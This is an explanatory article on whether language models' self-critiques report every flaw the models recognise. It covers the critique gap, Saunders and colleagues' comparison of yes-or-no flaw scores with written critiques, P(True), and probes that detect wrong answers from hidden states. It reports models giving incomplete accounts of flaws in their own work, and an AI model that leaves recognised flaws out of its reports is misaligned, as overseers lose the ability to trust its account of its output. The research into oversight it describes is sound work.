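# Do a language model's self-critiques report every flaw it recognises?

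## What a self-critique can leave out

A self-critique is a language model's account, in ordinary language, of what is wrong with its own output. A user can get one by asking the model for an answer and then asking it to criticise that answer. Developers use self-critiques to improve answers, to produce training material, and to help with oversight, in which people check an AI system's work, sometimes with AI assistance. How well these uses work depends on how fully the critique reports the output's flaws.

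A self-critique may omit a flaw because the model cannot detect it, but it may also omit a flaw that the model recognises on a different test. The critique gap is the set of flaws that a model recognises on some stated test but does not mention in its critiques. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) were the first to measure it, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

### One program, three bugs

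Suppose a teacher asks a model for a short program that takes a list of exam scores, drops the lowest and returns the average of the rest, or zero if nothing is left. The program should leave the original list unchanged. The model writes a few lines that sort the list, add up every score after the first and divide by the length of the list.

This program has three bugs. It includes the dropped score in the count it divides by, so 60, 80 and 100 give an average of 60 instead of 90. It crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. It also sorts the teacher's original list, so the scores no longer line up with the pupils' names.

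The teacher asks the model to critique the program. The model correctly replies that the program will crash on an empty list, but wrongly adds that it will mishandle negative scores. The teacher then opens a fresh session, pastes in the program and asks one yes-or-no question about each bug. The model again identifies the crash. It also correctly answers that the program divides by the wrong number, a bug its critique left out, but wrongly answers that the program leaves the original list unchanged.

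| Group | In the example | Real flaw? | Recognised on the test? | In the critique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised and reported | Crash on an empty list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognised but unreported | Wrong divisor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unrecognised | Reordered list | Yes | No | No |
| Reported but not real | Negative scores | No | Does not apply | Yes |

Only the wrong divisor belongs to the critique gap. A plain count would show that the critique missed two of the three bugs, but would not distinguish the wrong divisor from the reordered list. A better prompt might get the model to report the divisor. It is much less likely to get the model to report the reordered list if the model does not know that this way of sorting changes the original. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that improve models through written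 feedback, that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot supply what is missing. Running the program and comparing the list before and after would show that the order had changed.

A plain count of missed flaws can mix different kinds of miss, as a study of one model auditing another's code shows. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) collected 110 Python functions that passed the tests visible to their author but failed a hidden set. The auditor objected seriously to 10.7% of them in a single reading. Over eight independent readings, it objected at least once to 30.0% of them, but also to 16.0% of correct functions. So the auditor can catch some of what it misses in one reading by reading again. Other misses may hardly count as flaws. Three families of auditor never flagged 57 of the functions, and two AI raters judged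 that 44 of these depended on behaviour the written specification had left open. However, the raters made that judgement after the fact, and one of them was the agent that ran the study. The auditor came from a different vendor than the author, so this is not self-critique, but a count of what a self-critique misses has the same problem.

Any measurement of the gap also has to track complaints about flaws that don't exist, even though they aren't part of the gap, because a critic that lists every conceivable fault will leave very little unreported. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026) found that models frequently judge that correct code violates its requirements. Reviewers can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library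 OpenSSL had a security hole, but a practical test showed that the hole did not exist.

### Why a model might recognise a flaw it has just written

The model may be able to tell that the divisor is wrong even though it wrote it, partly because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Most people can verify a completed sudoku in a minute or two but would need far longer to solve it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave this intuition a mathematical form. They compared writing valid text with a yes-or-no task, "Is-It-Valid", in which half the items are valid statements and half are errors drawn at random. A model that writes text has to steer clear of every error open to it, so in effect it answers the validity question about each candidate. For a model fresh from its first stage of training, they proved that, roughly:

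rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on Is-It-Valid

A model that gets 10% of the validity questions wrong will therefore write errors at least about 20% of the time. The exact inequality subtracts two terms from this lower bound, the ratio of valid statements to possible errors and a measure of how far off the model's probabilities are, so the result is useful when both are small.

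This supports self-critique less than it might seem to, because the errors in the theorem are random, whereas the errors in a model's own answer are ones it found likely enough to write. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) observed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study at the AI company Anthropic, that models tend to find their own samples more plausible, which makes those samples harder to judge. Checking an answer can therefore be hard even when it is easier than producing one.

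Part of the explanation is that a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, continuing from everything it has already written. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied what follows from an early mistake. Asked whether 9677 is a prime number, GPT-4 wrongly answered that it is not, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said it is not. On questions of this sort, GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before any working, and the explanation then had to fit that answer. In fresh sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of the false claims in its own explanations, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

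Those two percentages may overstate how well the models recognise their errors, because the researchers tested them this way only on false claims, and a model inclined to answer "no" would have done well. The percentages also date from 2023. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering cut their errors sharply, but about 95% of the remaining wrong answers contained a claim the model could reject when asked about it separately.

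### What counts as recognising

Whether a model "recognises" a flaw depends on the test, and the teacher's test can be challenged because asking about the divisor directs the model to a line it may never have examined. A general question, such as whether the program has any bug, gives no such hint, but a "yes" would not locate the bug, since the model might mean the empty list. With either question, the teacher also needs to ask about sound parts of the program, because otherwise a model that calls everything flawed would appear to recognise every bug.

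A model can state the fact that reveals a flaw and still approve the work. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) had eleven commercial models translate short functions from Python 2, an old version of the programming language, into Python 3. They then showed each model the original and its own translation, without saying who had written the translation, and asked whether the two behaved the same. Among functions chosen because they are easy to translate wrongly, 262 translations changed the behaviour, and the models approved 83 of these (31.7%). In some approvals, the model stated the fact that should have led it to reject the translation. One model wrote, correctly, that dividing two whole numbers gives a whole number in Python 2 and a fraction in Python 3, but concluded that the result would be unchanged because the translation used the same division sign.

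That model did not recognise the flaw on the yes-or-no test, but it did on a looser test that searched its text for the relevant fact. The case seems most naturally read as a failure to apply a known rule, and it would count towards the critique gap only under the looser test. The overall figure of 31.7% also does not describe a typical model, because six of the eleven models approved none of their own faulty translations and one approved all of them.

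A distinction from philosophy helps to tell the tests apart. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between information that an outsider could recover from a system's internals, information that shapes what the system does, and information that shapes its judgements about its own work. A model could have the first kind without the other two.

Researchers can test whether a model recognises a flaw in four broad ways. They can ask it for a yes-or-no judgement of its answer and compare that with its critique. They can examine the numbers the model computes internally, either by looking for a pattern that goes with wrong answers or by translating the numbers into words. They can observe what the model does, for instance whether it catches an error in someone else's text that it left uncorrected in its own, as in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). Or they can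 plant the knowledge in the model, so that they know beforehand what a full critique would contain. The errors can be natural (the model made them) or planted (an experimenter inserted them), and results on planted errors may not hold for natural ones.

### Hidden states, probes and scores

Before a model produces a token, it passes the text through a series of processing stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token of the text. Ordinary users never see these hidden states, and researchers need access to the model's internals to record them.

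A probe is a small separate program that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. To build one that detects wrong answers, researchers collect many of the model's answers, label each as right or wrong, record the hidden states for each, and train the probe to predict the label from them. They then test the probe on answers that weren't used in training.

A model's "confidence" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. One is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues measure by showing a model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is true, and reading off the probability the model gives to the word "True". The other is verbalised confidence, which is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly certain". Verbalised confidence can be badly off even when the model sounds frank about its failings. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old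 Write?* (2026), six models had to identify which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence.

Probes, P(True) and verbalised confidence all produce a score for each answer, and researchers commonly compare such scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen flawed answer above a randomly chosen sound one. For example, if a probe gives each of five answers, two wrong and three right, a different suspicion score between 0 and 1, its AUROC is the fraction of the six wrong-right pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score.

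- The wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4.
- The right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones. The wrong answer at 0.4 scores higher than the right ones at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.6. The probe therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order matters, dividing all five scores by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.83, even though every answer would then have a very low suspicion score.

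Agolli cites a 2025 comparison by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 on one model and one set of questions, while asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.74. Some researchers base a formal definition of hidden knowledge on comparisons like this. But both scores are for judging whole answers. Even from a probe with an AUROC of 1, the teacher could learn only that the program was faulty, not that the fault was in the divisor.

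### Hallucination, poor calibration and failed repairs

Hallucination is a fault in the answer itself. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods. In their example, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A critique of such an answer could not be expected to supply the right date, but it could mention that the date was a guess. If a test showed that the model could recognise that it was guessing, leaving this out would be an instance of the critique gap. A hallucination that the model cannot tell from fact is an unrecognised flaw.

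A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. Such a model might give its exam-score program a P(True) of 0.1 and still write a critique that leaves out the divisor bug. An overconfident model might list all three bugs if asked for them.

Failure to repair a flaw occurs in the revision, after the critique. A critique can point out that the divisor is wrong even if the model's second version divides by the wrong number again. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of how models handle mistakes when they operate other software, treats failing to detect an error and failing to correct it as separate failures. It also records cases where a model corrects an error without having commented on it. If the exam-score model fixed the divisor after a critique that never mentioned it, the fix would be some evidence that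 the model had recognised the bug, though it might also have written a better line by chance.

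## Comparing a model's critiques with its yes-or-no judgements

One way to look for unreported flaws is to have the same model judge its answers and criticise them, then compare how well the judgements and the critiques separate good answers from bad. Saunders and colleagues did this at OpenAI in June 2022. Their models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still worth studying because it puts judgements and critiques on the same scale.

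### One model for every task

If the judge and the critic were different models, a gap between them might only mean that one model knew more than the other. Saunders and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a single model on all the tasks together, which means that they took a model that had already learned to predict text and trained it further on examples of what they wanted. From examples written by hired labellers, the model learned to:

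- answer a question
- say whether an answer contains any flaw, yes or no
- write a critique of an answer
- judge whether a critique is valid and helpful
- rewrite an answer, with or without a critique to work from

The researchers expected that if the model could use information about a mistake in one of these roles, it could also use it in the others. They repeated the training on five starting models of different ability to see how the results changed with scale.

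The model was trained jointly to judge and to critique, but the training set for the main task held about twice as many yes-or-no judgements (31,279) as critiques (15,277). This difference may explain part of any advantage that its judgements show.

That main task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. The labellers wrote over 6,000 questions of this kind about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Summaries have no answer key, so an answer counted as flawed if a labeller wrote any critique of it.

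The researchers also used four "synthetic" tasks for which a short program, called an oracle, can check both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | What the model has to do | What a valid critique names |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Choose true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that the values fail to satisfy |
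| Alphabetize | Put a list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answer multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

### The flaw score

To get a judgement, the researchers show the model the passage, the question and the answer, and ask whether there is anything to criticise. They don't wait for the model to write "Yes" or "No". They read off the probability that it gives to each word and calculate:

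flaw score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the flaw score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The researchers call the flaw score a "critiqueability score". They calculate a "helpfulness score" for each critique in the same way, by asking the model whether the critique is valid and helpful.

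A month later, Kadavath and colleagues published P(True), which is roughly the reverse of the flaw score because it is high when the model judges an answer to be right. They found that larger models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Models also judged an answer more accurately after seeing several other answers they had written to the same question. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know the right one. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, although the probabilities were less well calibrated there.

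These results are good evidence that models can judge their own answers to some degree, but P(True) never asks for a critique.

### Putting judgements and critiques on one scale

A flaw score is a number and a critique is a piece of text, so the two can't be compared directly. Saunders and colleagues got round this by using each of them to choose between answers, and then measuring how good the chosen answers were. With two answers to choose from, the procedure runs as follows:

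1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. For G (the generator), the researchers take an answer without any selection. Its quality is that of an average sample.
3. For D (the discriminator), they calculate the flaw score of both answers and keep the one with the lower score.
4. For C (the critic), the model writes one critique of each answer. A labeller decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe critique. An invalid critique counts as the least severe of all.
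5. Labellers, or the oracle on the synthetic tasks, assess the quality of the answers that each method kept.

Choosing the best of several answers this way is called best-of-N, and N was 2 for the main results. The critic has to write something even about a perfect answer, so the labeller checks its complaints and rejects the invalid ones.

The GD gap is the amount by which D exceeds G, and it shows whether the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. The GC gap is the amount by which C exceeds G, and it shows whether critiques that a person has checked can also be used to tell them apart. The CD gap is the amount by which D exceeds C. If it is positive, the model's yes-or-no judgements are a better guide to quality than the flaws it puts into words.

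Best-of-N has two advantages over counting how often the model's judgements are right. It needs no cut-off above which an answer counts as flawed. It also compares answers to the same question, so detecting which questions are harder doesn't raise the discriminator's score.

Labellers could assess quality by rating answers from 1 to 7, or by marking which ones had no flaw at all. The researchers also used a win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. G then has a win rate of 0.5 by definition. The highest win rate that D or C can reach is:

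1 − 1/(2N)

Suppose the ordinary answer is picked at random from the same N answers. With probability 1/N, it is the answer the method chose, and the tie scores a half. Otherwise, a perfect method always wins and scores 1. Its expected score is therefore (1 − 1/N) + 1/(2N) = 1 − 1/(2N), which gives a ceiling of 0.75 with two answers.

On tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, the win rate follows from accuracy:

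win rate = (1 + accuracy − accuracy of G) / 2

In an invented example, answers to a task are right 60% of the time on average. Choosing between two answers by critique raises this to 70%, and choosing by flaw score raises it to 75%.

| Method | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| G, average sample | 0.60 | (1 + 0.60 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.50 |
| C, chosen by critique | 0.70 | (1 + 0.70 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.55 |
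| D, chosen by flaw score | 0.75 | (1 + 0.75 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.575 |

Measured in win rate, the GD gap is 0.075, the GC gap is 0.05 and the CD gap is 0.025.

These numbers look small partly because selection only matters when one answer is right and the other is wrong. If every answer independently has a 60% chance of being right, 48% of pairs are mixed in this way, 36% have two right answers, and 16% have two wrong ones. Even a perfect method would therefore reach an accuracy of only 84%, or a win rate of 0.62. Among the mixed pairs, D picks the right answer about 81% of the time and C about 71%. These percentages are like AUROCs, except that both answers in each pair respond to the same question.

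### What the measurements showed

The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. So the models could tell their better answers from their worse ones, and their critiques contained information about the answers' quality.

The CD gap was positive on topic-based summarisation and 3-SAT, where selecting answers by the flaw score gave better answers than selecting them by the critiques. It was negative on addition, RACE and, according to an appendix, Alphabetize.

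On summarisation, the CD gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest, seemingly because critiquing and judging improved at about the same pace. Labellers found more of the larger models' self-critiques helpful, even though those models' answers were harder to fault. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' answers were free of criticism, compared with more than 30% of the best models'. On most of the synthetic tasks, the CD gap may have fallen as models grew, but on RACE it rose.

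Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. They also thought the gap would be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks than on synthetic ones. The first conclusion seems reasonable for summarisation, but it depends on D and C, and neither measures only what its name suggests.

### Why the gap can be negative

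A negative CD gap is puzzling at first, because a model that can name a flaw in an answer should be able to tell that the answer has one. The main explanation is that C gets outside help. A person or an oracle checks the model's critique, and a false complaint does no harm, so the model can offer criticisms in which it has little confidence. Nobody checks the flaw score before it is used to pick an answer.

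The invented task shows how much this help raises C's accuracy. When one answer in a pair is right and the other wrong, the oracle rejects any complaint about the right answer. If the critic names a real error in the wrong answer, C chooses correctly. If it doesn't, both critiques fail and C chooses at random. A critic that finds a real error in only 42% of wrong answers therefore gives C an accuracy of 71% on mixed pairs, the same as in the example. If the critic found a real error in more than about 63% of wrong answers, C would be more accurate than the discriminator and the CD gap would turn negative.

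RACE and addition suit this kind of search because each answer has only a few digits or choices that could be wrong. On RACE, the critic came close to the best result any selection method could achieve. The model was worse at deciding when to criticise than at producing a valid criticism.

Writing a critique may also help the model to judge, because the critique can serve as written reasoning, whereas the flaw score comes from a single word with no reasoning before it. If so, a negative gap would reflect a real advantage of critiquing and would remain without any help from the oracle.

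Separating these explanations requires removing the checker. Saunders and colleagues suggested doing this by using the model's own helpfulness score to decide which critiques are valid. They suspected that this version of the critic would do worse than the discriminator on the synthetic tasks, but did not test it there. They did test it on summarisation, where it performed about as well as the version with human checking, although the results were noisy.

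### What eight critiques changed

The basic version of C allows the critic one critique per answer. A model that recognises a flaw might leave it out of one critique but mention it in another, so the researchers also let it write eight critiques of each summary.

In one variant, the model picked the best of its eight critiques by helpfulness score, and the labeller saw only that one. In another, the labeller saw all eight and judged the answer by the most serious valid complaint. Both variants selected for better answers than a single critique, and showing all eight worked best. Even then, the critic seemed to do worse than the discriminator.

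Some of the original gap therefore came from asking for only one critique. The gap that remained after eight is better evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't express, though further attempts might have reduced it more. Extra critiques gave no clear benefit when the final decision was based on the model's helpfulness score instead of a labeller's judgement, which suggests that the model was better at producing a good critique than at identifying which of its critiques was good.

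### What the discriminator may be picking up

The flaw score may also draw on information unrelated to any specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that has learned to associate a particular labeller's writing style with summaries that attract criticism. It might give a summary in that style a high flaw score without detecting anything wrong with it. A critique that reported the style as the reason for the score would not be useful, because it would not identify a flaw in the summary.

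The same could be true of subtler cues. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain why a particular photograph doesn't show a dog. Similarly, a model could judge reliably that a summary is poor without being able to explain why. Whether this counts as recognising a flaw is partly a matter of definition, but the model would not have identified an error and left it out of its critique.

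Labellers' styles cannot explain the positive gap on 3-SAT, because no labeller wrote any of the answers. The discriminator must have been responding to something about the answers themselves. A 3-SAT answer is wrong only if it leaves some clause unsatisfied, and the critic has to name one such clause. The discriminator could have picked up signs that a set of values was unlikely to work without locating an unsatisfied clause.

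The labellers' judgements also make the summarisation results less certain. Labellers agreed with one another on only about 75% of comparisons, and the paper's experiments on human assistance showed that they missed flaws when working alone. If they overlooked the same flaws when they marked the training examples and when they judged the results, the discriminator would get credit for missing those flaws too.

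### One answer with a high flaw score

The paper prints ten randomly chosen samples from its largest model. In one, the model had to summarise the tension in a story about a couple who have been in an accident. It described the reader's uncertainty about the accident and the strain between the couple, with the man wanting to ease the conversation and the woman holding on to her anger. The model gave its own summary a flaw score of 0.879 and wrote eight critiques, two of which a labeller accepted.

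| Critique, in paraphrase | Model's helpfulness score | Labeller's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggests that the woman is holding on to anger | 0.917 | Accepted |
| The story never says that the man wants to ease the conversation | 0.886 | Rejected |
| The summary misrepresents the text | 0.726 | Rejected |
| The summary describes the tension poorly and omits necessary details | 0.687 | Rejected |
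| The story has only one layer of tension | 0.414 | Accepted |
| The summary doesn't capture the couple's relationship | 0.414 | Rejected |
| The summary leaves out the significance of the flat tyre | 0.088 | Rejected |
| The man is the one holding on to anger | 0.059 | Rejected |

The model was right that the summary had a flaw, and at least one of its critiques was useful. However, the basic version of C uses only one critique per answer. If that critique were drawn at random from these eight, the labeller would reject it three times out of four, and the summary would then count as sound. So a model can have a high flaw score for an answer and still critique it poorly.

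The flaw score in this sample may reflect the same points that the labeller accepted, so the sample doesn't prove that the model recognised a flaw its critiques left out. The number of accepted critiques is also an unreliable guide. In another of the ten samples, the labeller again accepted two of eight critiques, but the flaw score was only 0.248. In a third, the labeller accepted three critiques, but all three were about the same spelling mistake.

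### The CD gap and the critique gap

The CD gap is a difference between two averages, the critique gap is a set of particular flaws, and either can exist without the other.

The teacher's program for averaging exam scores has three bugs. If the model has also written a version with none, one valid complaint about the faulty program is enough to make the right choice under C. The model can report the crash on an empty list without mentioning the wrong divisor and still lead the labeller to the correct version. If this happened every time, the critic would do as well as a perfect discriminator and the CD gap would be zero or less, even though the divisor bug was never reported. Conversely, a discriminator that relied on writing style could produce a positive CD gap even if the critiques mentioned every flaw the model had identified.

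Saunders and colleagues experimented with having the model write a whole list of critiques, but switched to single critiques to keep the training setup simple. Because these models weren't asked for a complete account of what was wrong, it is not surprising that a single critique didn't give one. The CD gap is still a useful sign of how much critiques could improve, but showing that a model left out a particular flaw requires asking the model about that flaw.

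### Whether newer models show the same gap

A brief search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no replication of the CD gap on models from 2025 or 2026, though it may have missed one. It is therefore unclear whether the gap persists in current models. Today's models differ from those of 2022 in size and in how developers train them. Saunders and colleagues used only human-written examples in training, and noted that their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written.

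Some later work on critiques shows why judging and critiquing need separate measurements. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, for rating a critique as good whenever its verdict on the answer was correct. A model could reach the right verdict for bad reasons and still get full marks. Scoring critiques this way cannot detect the CD gap, because the score meant to measure C measures D again.

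*Critique-RL* (2025) treats the two abilities as separate training targets. It trains a critic in two stages by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In one example, the critic detects an error after the first stage but offers little help in fixing it. After the second stage, it detects the same error and adds a suggestion that leads to a correct answer. The example fits the idea that a model can learn to detect errors before it learns to say something useful about them. However, a chosen example can't show how large or common the difference is, and the study did not measure a CD gap.

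### Judging compared with generating

Much more research has compared how well models judge answers with how well they produce them, which corresponds to the GD gap. This comparison matters for self-critique because a model that can't judge its answers has little to report, but it doesn't show whether the model reports the flaws it finds.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, questioned whether judging is easier for models at all. Their study appeared at AAAI, an AI conference, in April 2025. They had each model write several answers to a question, then showed it the answers and asked it to pick the best. They compared the score of the picked answer with that of a randomly chosen one:

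DG-DIFF = score of the picked answer − score of a random answer

This is almost the same calculation as the GD gap. They applied it to 14 models, up to GPT-4-turbo, on mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of 56 comparisons, they found no statistically significant advantage for picking. GPT-4-turbo went from 93.6% to 94.3% on school mathematics problems. The small model LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on general knowledge, so it would have done much better choosing at random.

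Differences in how the models were prepared may explain why these results seem to conflict with the positive GD gaps of 2022. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of judgements, while Jiang and colleagues only gave theirs a prompt with two or three examples. Adding more examples or worked reasoning to the prompt did not consistently help, and neither did scoring the answers one by one. Jiang's models may have been poor at judging answers because they weren't trained to do it.

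The test also left little room for improvement in some cases. If a model answers 93.6% of questions correctly and usually gives the same answer each time, very few questions will offer a choice between a right answer and a wrong one. A statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that the advantage is zero, and the strongest models had small positive differences on nearly every task.

A further experiment suggests that the models had trouble rejecting their own mistakes because those mistakes were plausible. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers with obviously unsuitable ones, such as the correct answer to another question, the models became much better at choosing between answers.

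On questions of fact, newer models often judge better than they generate. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight small open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, they quickly lost the ability to produce the facts but kept much of the ability to verify them.

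The researchers then tested commercial models on real facts. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked whether a proposed score was correct, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If they ask the model about both scores, it will accept only Alice's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

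The 34-point difference between 84%, the average of the two verification figures, and 50% for generation is misleading, because a model that guessed would get half the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce a correct basketball score. Davidson and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the guessing rate, which leaves 0.34 out of a possible 0.50 for verification. That is still hard to compare with 0.50 out of a possible 1 for generation. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it measures everything by the quality of the answers, but this study did not test it. The experimenters also supplied the false answers, which may have been easier for the model to reject than its own.

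Models were not always better at verifying answers than at producing them. When Davidson and colleagues updated an invented fact by training a model on a new answer, the model began to produce the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. They call this a "multi-verse" state. They saw signs of it in commercial models, which were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given chart position if the song had held that position a week earlier or later. A model can therefore fail to recognise an outdated claim as a flaw in a yes-or-no test, even if it would give the current answer when asked directly.

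### Agreement is not accuracy

A model's judgements can also agree with its answers for the wrong reason. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then solve the rewritten question. If it chose another option, its solution was inconsistent with its rewrite. This kind of test needs no answer key because it compares the model only with itself.

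Agreement varied widely between models and between tests, and performance on the original questions did not explain the variation. The researchers then measured how often each of the ten models repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed a model had made in medical cases. The models that agreed with themselves more also tended to repeat more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their general medical knowledge.

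This link holds only when comparing one model with another. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. Ten models is a small sample, and the study was observational, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes. Some models may be inclined to say yes to whatever they see, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate this habit from a stable grasp of a concept. In self-critique, "no flaws" is weak evidence that an answer is sound if the model nearly always approves its own work.

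### When the scoring hides the ability

A measured gap of zero may result from the test rather than the model. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes an example from its own experiments. It tested whether models can tell valid from invalid reasoning on mathematics problems they cannot solve. The researchers began with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 51 competition problems it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. They set their success criteria in advance, and the model failed all of them.

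The authors then ran a broader set of measurements on models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They showed each model a chain of reasoning, either sound or with an error planted in it, and measured the probability the model assigned to a fixed final answer. If the model noticed the error, that probability should fall. It hardly changed in any of the models, which the authors took to mean that such models share a general limit on how well they can tell good reasoning from bad.

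A reviewer pointed out that the planted errors changed the reasoning but left the final answer visible in the text, so a model could assign that answer a high probability without using the steps before it. Even if the models were very sensitive to the reasoning, the test could not have detected it.

The researchers then tried four other approaches, including changing the visible answer and asking for a yes-or-no verdict. This time the models responded to the content of the reasoning, at every size for which the researchers could confirm the result. The verdicts of versions trained to follow instructions separated good reasoning from bad about five times as well as those of the base versions. On every problem, the models also assigned lower probability to the text at the point of the planted error. The original test with the small model still failed, so the corrected results don't show that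 a model can use this sensitivity to improve its answers to problems it cannot solve.

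## Detecting recognised flaws from hidden states

Even a model's yes-or-no judgement may leave out information that the model computed. A probe can detect some of that information in the hidden states. If a probe correctly classifies an answer as wrong while the model rates it as right, the model may have registered a flaw that neither its critique nor its judgement would reveal.

### How to train a probe

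To train a probe that detects wrong answers, researchers pair each of the model's labelled answers with the hidden state at one layer and one token. The probe is usually linear, which means that it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

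The h's are the numbers in the hidden state, and the researchers fit the weights (the w's) and the constant b. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the hidden state is (2, −1), the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −0.5, then z = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the probability is about 0.88. To fit the probe, the researchers leave the language model unchanged and adjust the weights until right answers in the training set tend to score high and wrong ones low.

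A linear probe is too simple to store facts such as who wrote a particular novel, so if it can separate right from wrong answers to new questions, the hidden states must contain information that helps distinguish them. The probe's success doesn't show that the model can use this information, because a probe finds only what Agolli describes as recoverable by an outsider.

### Which word to read

The choice of token to probe can matter a great deal. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the base and instruction-following versions of two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used ten sets of questions, including trivia, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and film reviews.

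A probe that finds nothing may have read the hidden state at the wrong token. Many earlier probes read it at the last token of the response. Orgad and colleagues read it at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the instruction-following version of Mistral, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. The best place to read is less clear in a program or an essay, which may have several flaws and no single word that contains the answer.

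### Probes compared with the model's own scores

The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-following models on three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model must identify which of two people "he" or "she" refers to. The token score is the best of several scores based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them. Where the researchers tried two versions of P(True), the table gives the better result.

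| Model and task | P(True) | Token score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, pronouns | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama, trivia | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Llama, mathematics | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe beats P(True) by at least 0.10 in every row, but P(True) is a weak baseline on some of these tasks. On pronouns, Mistral's judgements of its own answers were worse than guessing. The probe's lead over the token score is much smaller in some rows, and it had no lead on trivia with the base version of Mistral (0.84 for the probe against 0.85 for the token score).

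Part of the probe's success may also come from detecting hard questions. A probe that read Mistral's hidden state at the end of a trivia question, before the model had written any answer, reached 0.76. Since there was no answer yet to contain a mistake, this probe must have detected how likely the model was to get the question right.

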